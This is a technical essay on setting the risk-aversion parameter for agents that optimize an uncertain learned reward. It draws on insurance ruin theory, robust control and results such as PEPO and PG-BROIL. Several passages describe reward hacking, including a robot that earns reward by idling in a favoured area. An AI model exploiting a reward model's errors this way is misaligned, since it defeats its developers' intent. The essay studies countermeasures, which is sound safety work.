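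If the posterior is normal, α = 0.23 is stricter than necessary. A true reward that is R below CE then lies ασ/2 + R/σ standard deviations below the mean. This distance is smallest, at 3.03, when σ is about 13.2, so the probability of a shortfall larger than R is at most 0.12% instead of 1%. A developer who trusts that the posterior is normal could lower α to 0.135 and still keep this probability at or below 1% for every σ.

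Some developers may be able to name ψ but not R. They can use the entropic value at risk, as *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse planning, does. By the bound above, for any α, the reward falls below CE − |ln ψ|/α with probability at most ψ. The entropic value at risk is the highest such floor across all α. For a normal posterior and ψ = 1%, it is the mean minus 3.03 standard deviations. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) prefers this measure because α is hard to interpret and depends on the scale of the rewards. However, α now differs between options, so scores no longer add up across independent tasks. In the normal example, α is 1.5 for a standard deviation of 2 and 0.15 for a standard deviation of 20.

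The rule can also be used in reverse to find the tolerated loss that any α implies, as Tsanakas and Desli point out for insurers. Coste and colleagues' most effective setting, α = 1, implies a tolerated shortfall of 4.6 points at 1%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, judges comparing two answers that far apart would prefer the better one 99% of the time. Copying a KL coefficient of 0.05 gives α = 20, which implies a tolerated shortfall of 0.23 points. At that gap, judges would prefer the better answer only 56% of the time.

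### What an agent has in reserve

Some agents do have a reserve in the insurer's sense. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study an agent that learns by trial and error which of several actions works best, and must stop for good once its losses use up a budget B. Their main example is a medical trial, where an ethics committee might set B in advance. Suppose a success counts +1 and a failure −1, and the trial always uses a treatment that works 60% of the time. With a budget of 5 and no limit on the number of patients, the probability of ever having to stop is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or 13%. Reducing it below 1% requires a budget of at least 12. An agent that doesn't yet know which treatment is best may also use up the budget before it finds out. Riou and colleagues prove that no strategy can keep the resulting losses small in every case.

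An agent that trades with its own money has a reserve too, but its gains and losses compound. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) derives the corresponding rule. To keep the chance of ever falling below 70% of its starting wealth under 10%, the agent sets the risk parameter to ln 0.1 / ln 0.7, or about 6.5. This is Bühlmann's formula with the reserve measured in log wealth.

A chatbot has no such account. Good answers don't build up a reserve that bad ones draw down, and they don't compensate users harmed by a bad one. The developer therefore has to set R by judging, in the reward model's own units, how far below its score an answer may fall before someone should have prevented it. The 20 points in the worked case could suit a robot whose designer wrote the reward by hand, but under Bradley–Terry a 20-point gap means odds of 485 million to one that a judge prefers the better answer.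 A shortfall of 3 points, which judges would notice 95% of the time, is a more sensible limit for a chatbot and gives α = 1.5.

The organization behind the agent has money and insurance, which are sometimes the real reserve, but both are limited. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Bühlmann's rule suits losses that somebody can absorb. If a loss is too large for any reserve, its probability must itself be acceptable, and an R taken from a balance sheet doesn't help judge whether it is.

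Bühlmann's approach of starting from the total carries over more easily than the reserve itself. Suppose a developer runs 100 agents on unrelated tasks and can tolerate a 1% chance of a total shortfall of 2,000 points or more. The developer might divide this limit equally, giving each agent a limit of 20 points and so an α of 0.23. If the agents' errors are independent, that α is 100 times larger than necessary. Their certainty equivalents add up to that of the total, so every agent can use α = 4.605/2,000, or 0.0023. Separate limits make sense only if a large loss by a single agent is unacceptable in itself.

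The developer must also decide how long the reserve has to last. Bühlmann criticizes insurers who start afresh when their business grows, counting past profits toward the new reserve. He considers this a hidden dividend that changes the probability of ruin. A developer who restores an agent's loss limit every month does something similar. Each month then carries its own 1% risk of a breach, and the chance of at least one breach over 100 independent months could reach 63%.

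### Errors that recur

Lundberg's bound depends on claims being independent from year to year. A bad year for storms doesn't make another much more likely, so an insurer with a large enough reserve can survive it. Errors in a reward model aren't independent in this way, because the same model scores every decision.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a reward model overrates some kind of answer so much that the agent loses an average of 0.1 points per decision compared with the default. If nobody corrects the error, the total loss passes 20 points after about 200 decisions and 2,000 after about 20,000, so no reserve can bring the probability of ruin below 5%.

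Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, prove the general version for insurance. In their model, all claim sizes depend on one fixed, unknown parameter. As the reserve grows, the probability of ruin falls only as far as the probability that the parameter makes average claims exceed premiums. Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel (2013), in *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities under dependence*, found that for a wide class of such models, the probability of ruin approaches A + B/u as the reserve u grows. If A is 5% and B is 1, a reserve of 20 gives about 10% and one of 40 gives 7.5%. With independent claims, doubling the reserve would cut a 1% bound on that probability to 0.01%.

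Using several suppliers may not make losses independent again. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that AI losses can be correlated even among clients of different providers.

Some kinds of dependence are less harmful. *Discrete time risk models with m-dependent random variables* (2025) derives bounds similar to Lundberg's for claims that are related only if at most m periods apart. An error that the developer reliably finds and fixes within a set number of decisions is closer to this case. Albrecher and colleagues show that the exponential decline returns if premiums exceed average claims even at the worst value of the parameter. For an agent, this would mean choosing only options that beat the default on average under every reward model the developer considers credible.

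Lundberg's bound can fail when an insurer's mix of customers changes over time and the insurer calculates α from the long-run average mix. Guérin, Mandjes and colleagues (2026) found this in *Insurance risk models in a heterogeneous time-dependent population*, which studies customers who move between two groups, such as infected and healthy people during an epidemic. Training also changes the mix of outputs that an agent produces, so an α that was right for the average output may be too small during a run of riskier ones.

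The bound for a single decision avoids all this, because it involves only one reward. It can also cover many decisions, if the aim is to prevent any one of them from going badly wrong. With 1,000 decisions and a limit of 0.001% on each, the chance that any of them falls more than 20 points short is at most 1%, however closely their errors are related. This requires an α of 0.58, only two and a half times the value for one decision. The bound doesn't limit the total of many small losses. To limit that, the developer would have to apply the formula to the agent's total reward, which brings in the problems of planning over many steps.

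The single-decision bound does require a correct posterior. If the posterior is correct given everything the agent knew when it chose, the bound holds even for the winner among thousands of options. If it is wrong, the bound can fail quickly. For example, with a normal posterior whose standard deviation was 13.2, α = 0.23 gave a 0.12% chance of a shortfall over 20. That chance rises to 6.5% if the true standard deviation is twice as large, or if the standard deviation is right but the posterior mean is 20 points too high. Optimization tends to find this second kind of error. Hahami and colleagues suggest that when developers tune the penalty by trial and error, the tuned value may be making up for a badly calibrated posterior. A value calculated from R and ψ does not correct for bad calibration.

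## Setting the risk parameter from data

Developers who can't say how large a loss they would tolerate can still ask how far the posterior might be from the truth. They can answer part of that question with data they already have.

### Detection error

Macroeconomists have a similar problem when they model households and investors who distrust their own forecasts. They need a number for the strength of that distrust, and they may not be able to infer it from behaviour. In the 1999 model covered by QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a household that doubts its income forecasts saves extra as a precaution, but a more patient household that trusts its forecasts saves exactly as much. Data on consumption and savings therefore can't separate distrust from patience.

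Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, instead used a standard from statistics, under which a decision-maker should guard against an alternative to the current model only if the historical record is too short to tell the two apart.

For a learned reward, the alternative is the distribution that the imagined adversary substitutes for the posterior. If the posterior is normal, the adversary keeps its variance and lowers its mean by ασ², as QuantEcon shows. A larger α therefore moves the alternative further from the posterior and makes it easier to detect.

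Suppose a developer has gold labels for n responses of the kind the agent selects. Each has a posterior standard deviation of σ, and the errors are independent. If the posterior is right, the gold rewards differ from the predicted means by zero on average. If the adversary's version is right, they fall short by ασ² on average. The best test, when both versions are equally likely beforehand, picks the one closer to the observed average. That average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the midpoint between the two versions is ασ²/2 from each. The test therefore picks the wrong one with probability

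Φ(−(ασ²/2) / (σ/√n)) = Φ(−√n · ασ/2)

With σ = 1 and n = 25, an error rate of 10% requires 2.5α = 1.28, so α is about 0.51. Other cases with σ = 1 give these values:

| Gold labels | α at 20% error | α at 10% error | α at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The error rate is a convention, but lowering it from 20% to 5% only doubles α. The number of labels matters more, and the agent becomes less cautious as it gets more of them, which seems right.

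Noise and correlated errors often reduce the information in the labels. If each gold label has random noise with a standard deviation of 2, α rises from 0.51 to 1.15. If the reward model's errors on different responses have a correlation of 0.2, the 25 labels contain only as much information as 4.3 independent ones, and α rises to 1.23.

If nobody has labelled a kind of response, n is zero and the test is a coin flip whatever α is, so no finite α brings the error rate down to 10%. The method therefore gives no answer in the unfamiliar cases where reward hacking is most likely. Labels collected before a round of training may also be weak evidence about the outputs that come after it. The method ignores the stakes too, because an overrated joke and an overrated drug dose are equally hard to detect if the errors are the same size in reward units. If the labels already show a clear shortfall,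 the developer should correct the posterior mean before choosing α.

### Confidence bounds

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. Its estimates, like a reward model's, are least reliable where data are sparse. In 2021, Jin, Yang and Wang showed that subtracting a margin of error from each estimate gives a guarantee about the resulting policy. In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao extended the approach to rewards learned from human comparisons.

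For a single choice, the argument takes a few lines. Let r̂(y) be the estimated reward of response y, measured relative to a fixed reference response, and let Γ(y) be a margin wide enough that, with probability 95%, every estimate is within its margin of the true reward r(y). The agent picks the response ŷ with the highest r̂ − Γ. For any other response y*, including the best one,

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2Γ(y*)

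The outer steps hold because the estimates are within their margins, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest penalized score. ŷ is therefore at most 2Γ(y*) worse than y*. This bound depends only on how well the data cover y*. An agent that maximizes r̂ alone can lose as much as Γ(ŷ) + Γ(y*), and Γ(ŷ) can be very large because the search may end where the data are sparse.

The guarantee is weak if good responses are rare in the data, and it fails if the margins are too narrow. The width they need depends on how many estimates must be right at once. Suppose the reward model has a Bayesian last layer with 512 weights and its posterior is correct. A 95% margin for one response is 1.96 standard deviations. For 100 candidates, a Bonferroni correction widens it to 3.48. A margin that covers every response the embedding could represent must be 23.8 standard deviations.

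Proofs also have to allow for uninformative comparisons. When two responses are five points apart, judges almost always choose the same one, so their choice carries about 1/38 as much information as a choice between two equally good responses. If most comparisons in the data are close, a bound that allows for five-point gaps everywhere can be six times as wide as the data justify.

Margins this wide can stop the agent from improving. Suppose the standard deviation of a response's estimated reward is only 0.1. With a margin of 23.8 standard deviations, the agent picks the response over a default whose reward is well known only if it leads by 2.4 points, enough for judges to prefer it 92% of the time. With a margin of 3.48 standard deviations, the response needs a lead of only 0.35 points, at which judges would prefer it 59% of the time.

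A narrower margin can be enough because the agent doesn't need every estimate to be right. The same is true of sets of possible probability distributions, which are usually made large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that smaller sets can give the same guarantee for the quantity of interest, even if they have little or no chance of containing the true distribution.

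*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* gets its pessimism from an ensemble rather than a computed margin. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts, trains a policy on each, and gives every response the lowest probability any policy gives it, with a correction for offsets and rescaling. The paper proves a guarantee like the one above for finite sets of prompts and responses. In theory, L should be the smallest number that ensures pessimism.

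A rough calculation shows how L, the number of parts the data is split into, acts as a risk parameter. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest of five independent estimates is below the truth 97% of the time. Each model is trained on only a fifth of the data, so the standard deviation of its estimate is √5 times that of a model trained on all of it. The lowest of the five therefore averages 2.6 full-data standard deviations below the mean, and with ten parts the lowest averages 4.9 below. In the experiments, on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, the developers treated L as a setting to tune. A second setting, which shifts the training loss toward caution, made little difference over the range they tried.

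### Tying α to the KL coefficient

Hahami and colleagues need no further data to set α, because they also use the KL coefficient β as the adversary's penalty. This makes α = 1/β and the weight on the variance 1/(2β).

The tie has two attractions. Doubling all the rewards and β leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so α adjusts to the units automatically. It also makes the agent more cautious when optimization is harder, which is when it finds more of the reward model's errors. With a normal posterior, the policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by

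exp(μ/β − σ²/(2β²))

and rescales. Halving β doubles the weight on the mean and quadruples the weight on the variance. Take the two earlier responses, one with mean 1 and variance 4 and the other with mean 0.8 and variance 0.4. With β = 1, the tied policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 0.2. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by about 0.001.

Hahami and colleagues grant the objection to tying α to β, which is that the two coefficients serve different purposes. Developers set β for many reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the reward, such as keeping the text fluent. If a developer lowers β from 0.1 to 0.05 because the reference policy is poor and needs to change a lot, the tie raises α from 10 to 20, although nobody has found new problems with the reward model. If the developer instead finds evidence that the posterior is reliable, α doesn't change. Best-of-N has no KL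 coefficient, so the tie can't be used to set α there.

The tie also means that any error in the variance produces a proportional error in the penalty. For example, a Bayesian last layer that omits the factor p(1 − p) can compute a quarter of the correct variance, and the agent then applies a quarter of the intended penalty.

Hahami and colleagues mention a looser version that uses cβ in place of β for the adversary, where c sets the amount of pessimism relative to the KL penalty. This version still adjusts to units automatically, but c has to be chosen, and there is no special reason to set it to 1. With β = 0.05, for example, c would have to be about 39 to match the α of 0.51 from the detection rule.

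For a response with a standard deviation of 1, the rules so far can give values of α that differ by a factor of almost 100. Detection error with 25 labels gives an α of 0.51. A margin of 3.48 standard deviations subtracts as much as a variance penalty with α = 7, and a margin of 23.8 subtracts as much as one with α = 48. Tying α to the KL penalty, with β = 0.05, gives 20. Because the rules disagree this much, a developer should compare the effects of different values before choosing one.

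### The robustness frontier

A frontier plots the mean reward lost at each value of α against the reduction in risk. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) studied its shape near α = 0 in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*. They consider a decision-maker who has a sample of past outcomes and plans against an adversary who can distort the sample, subject to a penalty. A little robustness reduces the variance of the reward on new data to first order, but reduces the mean only to second order.

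The same calculation works for a learned reward. Let m(x) be the mean reward of a policy with some adjustable setting x, and v(x) its variance under the posterior. The agent maximizes m − (α/2)v. With α = 0, the best x is where m′ is zero. A small α moves it by a distance Δ, with m″Δ = (α/2)v′, and so

change in variance ≈ v′Δ = αv′² / (2m″)

change in mean ≈ m″Δ²/2 = α²v′² / (8m″)

Mean reward and variance both fall, because m″ is negative at a maximum. Doubling a small α doubles the reduction in variance but quadruples the loss of mean reward. The loss is about α/4 units of mean reward per unit of variance removed, so removing the first units lowers mean reward very little.

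Suppose an agent can use an unfamiliar style of answering to any degree x, with mean reward 2x − x² and variance 4x². The best x is then 1/(1 + 2α):

| α | Best x | Mean reward | Variance | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 4.00 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.992 | 3.31 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.972 | 2.78 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.889 | 1.78 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.556 | 0.44 | 89% |

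Best-of-N picks from a discrete set of responses, but over many prompts the result is much the same. A small α changes the winner only where the runner-up's mean is lower by less than α/2 times the difference in variance. The share of prompts where this happens and the largest possible loss per switch both grow roughly in proportion to α, so the total loss is roughly proportional to α².

Gotoh and colleagues suggest estimating the frontier with the bootstrap, which treats random resamples of the data as new datasets. For a reward model, a developer would draw comparisons with replacement, refit the model, let the agent choose at each α, and score its choices with models fitted to other resamples. This takes little compute if the developer refits only the last layer. Gotoh and colleagues found that choosing a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, without looking at the frontier can lead to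 very conservative decisions.

A frontier shows the trade-offs between values of α but not which value to use. Choosing the α with the highest estimated mean is a poor rule because the mean is almost flat near α = 0, so the choice will depend on noise. Bootstrap resamples also have the same gaps as the original data, so if no comparison tested a certain trick, no resample will include one that did.

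### Frontiers over a posterior of reward functions

Brown and colleagues built their method, BROIL, to trace such a frontier for agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. It measures risk with CVaR across reward functions drawn from the posterior, and maximizes

w · (mean return) + (1 − w) · CVaR

The papers write λ for w. With w = 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and with w = 0 it considers only the worst cases. When the number of situations is finite and the agent knows how its actions change them, the problem is a linear program. A laptop can solve it in a few hundred seconds when there are thousands of situations.

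In the factory example from earlier, they drew 2,000 reward functions. As w fell below 1, the planner began to replace parts sometimes, and at w = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. In their grid example, with one demonstration and the worst 5% of reward functions, BROIL did better on both measures than an older method that ignored risk and another that planned for the worst case.

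PG-BROIL, the extension in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, doesn't need to know how actions change the robot's situation. At each training step, it estimates the policy's return under every sampled reward function and gives extra weight in the update to those under which the policy does worst. This requires more scoring but no additional experience.

The first tests gave the robot a known distribution over rewards. In one, it could take a short cut through a grey area that was worth +5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. With w near 1 it drove straight through, at w = 0.45 it partly avoided the area, and at low values it went almost entirely around it. But the policy trained with w = 0 was worse than the one trained with w = 0.2 on both mean return and CVaR. Updates that depend only on the worst few reward functions are unstable. Replacing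 CVaR with the entropic measure gave similar results. A frontier from actual training can therefore bend back at the cautious end, where lowering w makes both measures worse, so no developer should pick a point there.

The later tests used a posterior learned from a person's rankings of pairs of demonstrations. The table compares PG-BROIL with a planner that used the mean of the same posterior, except in the boxing game, where it compares PG-BROIL with all five other methods.

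| Task | Ranked pairs | Without PG-BROIL | PG-BROIL | w and tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting trash | 3 | 1.6 pieces, 1.2 steps in the forbidden area | 8.4 pieces, 0.1 steps | 0.8, worst 5% |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 5 | 94.5 steps on target, 13.5 in the uncertain area | 102.0 steps on target, 1.7 | 0.15, worst 10% |
| Atari boxing | 3 | Score of 1.7 or less | Score of 23.9 | 0.3, worst 10% |

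The trash task resembles reward hacking. In the demonstrations, staying in the white area correlated with a higher ranking, so the mean reward assigned about as much value to staying there as to picking up trash, and the robot could earn reward by doing little. Many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative value, so the risk-averse robot could not count on being rewarded for staying there and collected trash instead.

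These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the value of caution. The trash lay inside the white area, so a perfect optimizer of the mean reward would have stayed there and collected it too. Some of the gain may have come from making the reward easier to optimize. The arm and boxing results come from only three training runs each, with large spreads.

They also do not point to a common setting. For a normal posterior, the objective reduces to the mean minus (1 − w)k standard deviations, where k is 2.06 for the worst 5% and 1.75 for the worst 10%. The settings in the table correspond to penalties of about 0.4, 1.5 and 1.2 standard deviations. These figures are rough because the posteriors were not normal, but they differ by a factor of more than three across simple tasks.

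For the trash and boxing tasks, the paper reports the results for the best w. That choice alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the trash task, but someone with a new robot would not know in advance which w is best. They couldn't find it from the frontier over the posterior either. Risk aversion can only lower the average reward under the posterior mean, but it did better by the true measure in all three tasks, so detecting such a gain requires checking against the true measure.

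### A sweep on fresh gold labels

The most direct way to set α is to try several values and collect gold labels on what the agent selects at each. Coste and colleagues chose α = 1 this way. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the posterior, and it compensates for a variance estimate that is uniformly too large or too small.

With best-of-N, a sweep over α takes fairly little compute and labelling, because the developer generates one pool of responses per prompt, reranks it for every α, and needs labels only for the winners. Neighbouring values of α often pick the same winner, so ten values on 400 prompts can take far fewer than 4,000 labels. With reinforcement learning, every value needs its own training run. A value found with best-of-16 may also be too small for a harder search, which reaches responses with larger errors.

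The developer risks tuning α to the check. Suppose ten values of α are equally good, and the developer scores each on 100 separate prompts. If the gold rewards have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of 0.2. By the optimizer's curse, the highest-scoring value will look about 0.3 points better than it is. If the developer repeats this over ten rounds and keeps the best of the 100 results, the overestimate rises to about 0.5. Using the same prompts for every α reduces the problem, because the settings then share most of their noise. The developer should still hold back a separate set of prompts, label the final agent's responses to them once, and report only that result.

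The mean reward is flat near its peak, so the α with the highest score is rarely much better than its neighbors. A common rule in statistics is to choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. The equivalent here is to choose the largest α within that range. In the table for the agent with the unfamiliar style, a standard error of 0.03 would give α = 0.1, which reduces the mean reward by 2.8% and the variance by 31%.

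The gold labels also need to be accurate where the reward model is wrong. If they come from a stronger model trained on similar judgments, both models may overrate the same long or flattering answers. Hacked answers will then count as good ones, and the sweep will favour an α that is too small.

A sweep over α can miss rare disasters if it tests too few prompts. If an agent with a low α produces a disastrous answer once in 1,000 prompts, a check of 400 prompts has a 67% chance of finding none. The low α will then look safe and slightly better on average. A developer who suspects such failures should search for them deliberately, or set a minimum α based on the largest loss they will tolerate and sweep only above it.

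## Adjusting the parameter to reward units, problem size and the breakdown limit

A value of α that suits one reward model can be far too large or too small for another. α has units of one over reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Its effect also depends on how finely the agent divides its work into steps. With some posteriors, every option scores minus infinity once α passes a certain limit.

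### Reward units

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by c and uses a new parameter α′. The certainty equivalent becomes

−(1/α′) ln E[exp(−α′cr)]

When rewards are multiplied by c, setting α′ = α/c makes the new certainty equivalent exactly c times the old one, so the ranking of options stays the same. For example, the earlier response with mean 1 and variance 4 is worth 0.5 points when α = 0.25. In tenths of a point, it has mean 10 and variance 400, and α = 0.025 gives the same value, 5 tenths. Leaving α at 0.25 would give −40 tenths.

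A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without its units. In the QuantEcon lecture on cautious households, the plotted values correspond to α between 0 and 0.00006. Even values this small can represent meaningful risk aversion, because utility there is a squared distance from a consumption target of 32, added up over hundreds of quarters, so a small change in circumstances can move it by many points. The product ασ, where σ is the posterior standard deviation, is easier to compare between problems because its units cancel. For a normal posterior, the penalty is ασ/2 standard deviations.

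A developer can accidentally change the units of reward by replacing one reward model with another. Two models that rank all answers identically can have score gaps that differ by a factor of two, for example because one set of judges was more consistent. To correct for this, the developer can score the same pairs of answers with both models, measure the ratio of the new gaps to the old ones, and divide α by that ratio.

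Normalization during training causes a similar problem. Many training programs divide scores by their standard deviation, and some do this separately for each prompt, using the answers sampled for it. Suppose α = 1 applies to the normalized scores. This amounts to α = 0.2 per original point on a prompt whose answer scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and α = 10 on one where the standard deviation is 0.1 points, so the agent is most risk-averse where its choice matters least. If the program divides the scores but leaves the variance in the original units, the error is reversed, and the two prompts get α = 5 and α = 0.1. Subtracting the penalty before normalizing avoids both errors.

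If the rewards are transformed nonlinearly, no single α can restore the original preferences. For example, a sigmoid function, which maps all scores into the range from 0 to 1, turns −5 into 0.007 and −10 into 0.00005, so the difference between a bad answer and a disastrous one almost disappears.

If an agent repeats a task n times and the reward model makes the same error each time, the total reward is n times the single reward. Dividing α by n, as one would for a change of units, would keep the agent's choices the same, but makes sense only if the developer will tolerate n times the loss. If the tolerated loss is fixed, α should stay the same and the agent should become more cautious. If the errors are independent, the entropic scores add up, so the same α gives the same choices. Bühlmann's α fell by a factor of √2 when his portfolio doubled, but only because investors also added to the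 reserve.

### How α limits the size of an action

Some agents choose how much to do as well as what to do. Suppose an action of size s has an expected gain of ms and a variance of vs². The agent maximizes

ms − (α/2)vs²

Setting the derivative, m − αvs, to zero gives the best size, s = m/(αv). With m = 1 and v = 4, the agent chooses s = 1 when α = 0.25 and s = 0.0125 when α = 20. The action always goes in the direction that raises expected reward, but strong aversion shrinks it nearly to zero.

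A KL penalty also shrinks actions, and the two effects add up. Suppose the reference policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best policy is then another normal distribution, whose mean is

m / (β + αv)

With m = 1, v = 4 and β = 0.5, the average action is 2 for a risk-neutral agent, 0.67 with α = 0.25 and 0.22 with α = 1. When αv is much larger than β, changing the KL coefficient β has little effect on the average action.

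Investors also have to choose how large to make such a parameter. Robert Merton's 1969 rule puts a share (μ − r)/(γσ²) of wealth into stocks, where μ − r is their expected return above the safe rate, σ is their volatility and γ is the investor's risk aversion. *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* (Balter, Maenhout and Xing, 2023) uses American figures of 7.39% for μ − r and 15.98% for σ. With γ = 3, the rule puts 96% of wealth into stocks. If doubt about the expected return adds 3 to γ, the share falls to 48%, and if it adds 27, to 10%.

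If the penalty is instead k times the standard deviation of the gain, which is s√v, the score is (m − k√v)s. The agent then takes the largest possible action if k is below m/√v and does nothing if k is above it. Adding a variance penalty gives a best action size of (m − k√v)/(αv), which can be exactly zero.

Caution about one option can also lead an agent to choose more of another. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004) found that an investor who distrusts the model may hold more risky assets in total than one who trusts it. With two risky assets, the investor holds less of one and more of the other. A developer who raises α should therefore check which options the agent chooses instead.

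### The breakdown limit

In control problems, too much risk aversion can leave the agent with no acceptable action. David Jacobson introduced the standard version of the problem in 1973, and Peter Whittle developed its theory in work published in 1981 and 1990. The change in the system's state is a linear function of its current state and the controller's action, plus normally distributed noise. Costs grow with the square of the state and of the action. The controller minimizes the entropic measure of total cost C, (1/α) ln E[exp(αC)].

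For a single step, let the cost be ½Px², where x is pure noise with mean 0 and variance W. The average of exp(αPx²/2) is an integral over x whose exponent is

αPx²/2 − x²/(2W) = −½(1/W − αP)x²

If αPW is less than 1, the exponent is negative and the integral gives 1/√(1 − αPW). The entropic cost is therefore

−ln(1 − αPW) / (2α)

If αPW is 1 or more, the exponential of the cost grows at least as fast as the probability of large noise shrinks, and the integral is infinite. With PW = 1, the cost behaves as follows:

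| α | Entropic cost | Mean plus α/2 times the variance | Standard deviation of the adversary's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.75 | Unbounded |

The last column describes the imagined adversary who replaces the noise distribution. At α = 0.99, the controller acts as if the noise were ten times as large as it actually is. The variance rule does not show the breakdown limit because it uses only the first two terms of the entropic formula.

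Longer tasks have a lower limit, because a disturbance now also causes costs later. Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of course slides, gives the general recursion. Suppose the next state is x + u + w, where u is the action and w is noise with variance 1, and each step costs ½(x² + u²). Let P measure the cost of a deviation from some step onward. It starts at 1 for the final state, and for each earlier step the controller replaces it with

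1 + P / (1 + (1 − α)P)

The entropic cost is finite only if αP stays below 1 at every step. The limit on α is 1 for one noisy step, 0.59 for two and 0.52 for three, and it approaches 0.5 as the task gets longer. An α of 0.7 would therefore work on a one-step test but give every policy an infinite cost on a two-step task.

The equations in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2025) imply that the breakdown limit also falls as the controller explores more widely. Lleo and Runggaldier add deliberate random variation to the controller's actions and turn the problem into a game without risk aversion. In this game, an adversary can shift both the system's noise and the random part of the actions, but incurs a penalty for each. Once the controller's risk aversion reaches the limit, the adversary can cause unlimited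 harm.

### Controllers near the limit

H-infinity control designs robust controllers by minimizing the worst-case ratio of total loss to disturbance energy, which is the sum of the squared disturbances. It doesn't assign probabilities to disturbances. In 1988 Keith Glover and John Doyle connected this method to risk-sensitive control. With normal noise, the entropic formula gives the adversary a penalty proportional to disturbance energy, weighted by 1/α. At the breakdown limit, this weight is so small that no controller can stop the adversary from causing loss that exceeds its penalty. The limit therefore identifies the smallest worst-case ratio that any controller can achieve.

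In the long version of the example, the controller always responds to a deviation by pushing back in proportion to it:

| α | Push against a deviation of 1 | Average cost per step under random noise | Cost per step if every disturbance is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| 0.5, the limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A steady push in one direction is the worst disturbance for these controllers. An α of 0.25 cuts the cost under that disturbance by 24% and raises the average cost by only 3%. At the breakdown limit, the average cost is 24% higher than the risk-neutral controller's.

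Here more aversion makes the controller act more strongly, whereas in the earlier examples it made the agent act less. An investor can reduce uncertainty by buying fewer stocks, but a controller faces the same disturbances whatever it does, so it protects itself by correcting for them more strongly. Aversion to uncertainty about a learned reward will usually restrain an agent that could leave things alone, but it may push an agent into action if the uncertainty is about how bad inaction is.

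The Stanford slides show the same diminishing returns in an example with a chain of linked variables. Raising α from 0 to 1.25 increased the average cost by about 5% and reduced its standard deviation by 8%. Raising it further to 2 increased the average cost by about another 15% but reduced the standard deviation by only 2%.

Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk-Sensitive Control*, prove a guarantee of this kind for random disturbances, bounding the average power of a system's output by the power of its input. Lim and Zhou (2001), in *Risk-Sensitive Control with HARA Utility*, argue that exponential and H-infinity controllers, which offer such guarantees, may perform poorly in normal conditions because the exponential puts so much weight on the largest costs. They propose minimizing the average of the cost raised to a power instead. Under Gaussian noise this average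 is always finite, so there is no breakdown. For linear systems with quadratic costs, they prove that their controller is the ordinary one for a system with more noise. They expect it to do better in normal conditions but do not show this conclusively.

### When a reward posterior breaks down

A reward posterior breaks down in the same way if very low rewards are too likely. The entropic score is finite only if E[exp(−αr)] is finite, so the probability of a low reward must shrink faster than exp(−αr) grows. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, point out that this average may be finite only up to some value of α, and they connect that value to breakdown in control theory. The shape of the lower tail decides what happens:

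| Posterior | Values of α that give a finite score |
|---|---|
| Any posterior with a lowest possible reward, including a finite ensemble | All |
| Normal | All, but the score falls without limit as α grows |
| Exponential lower tail, with the probability of a shortfall t proportional to exp(−t/b) | Below 1/b |
| Power-law lower tail, such as Student's t | Only zero |

For example, a Laplace distribution has exponential tails. With mean 1 and variance 4, its limit is α = 0.71. At α = 0.25 its score is 0.47, close to the 0.50 of a normal posterior with the same mean and variance. At α = 0.7 its score is −4.6, compared with −0.4 for the normal.

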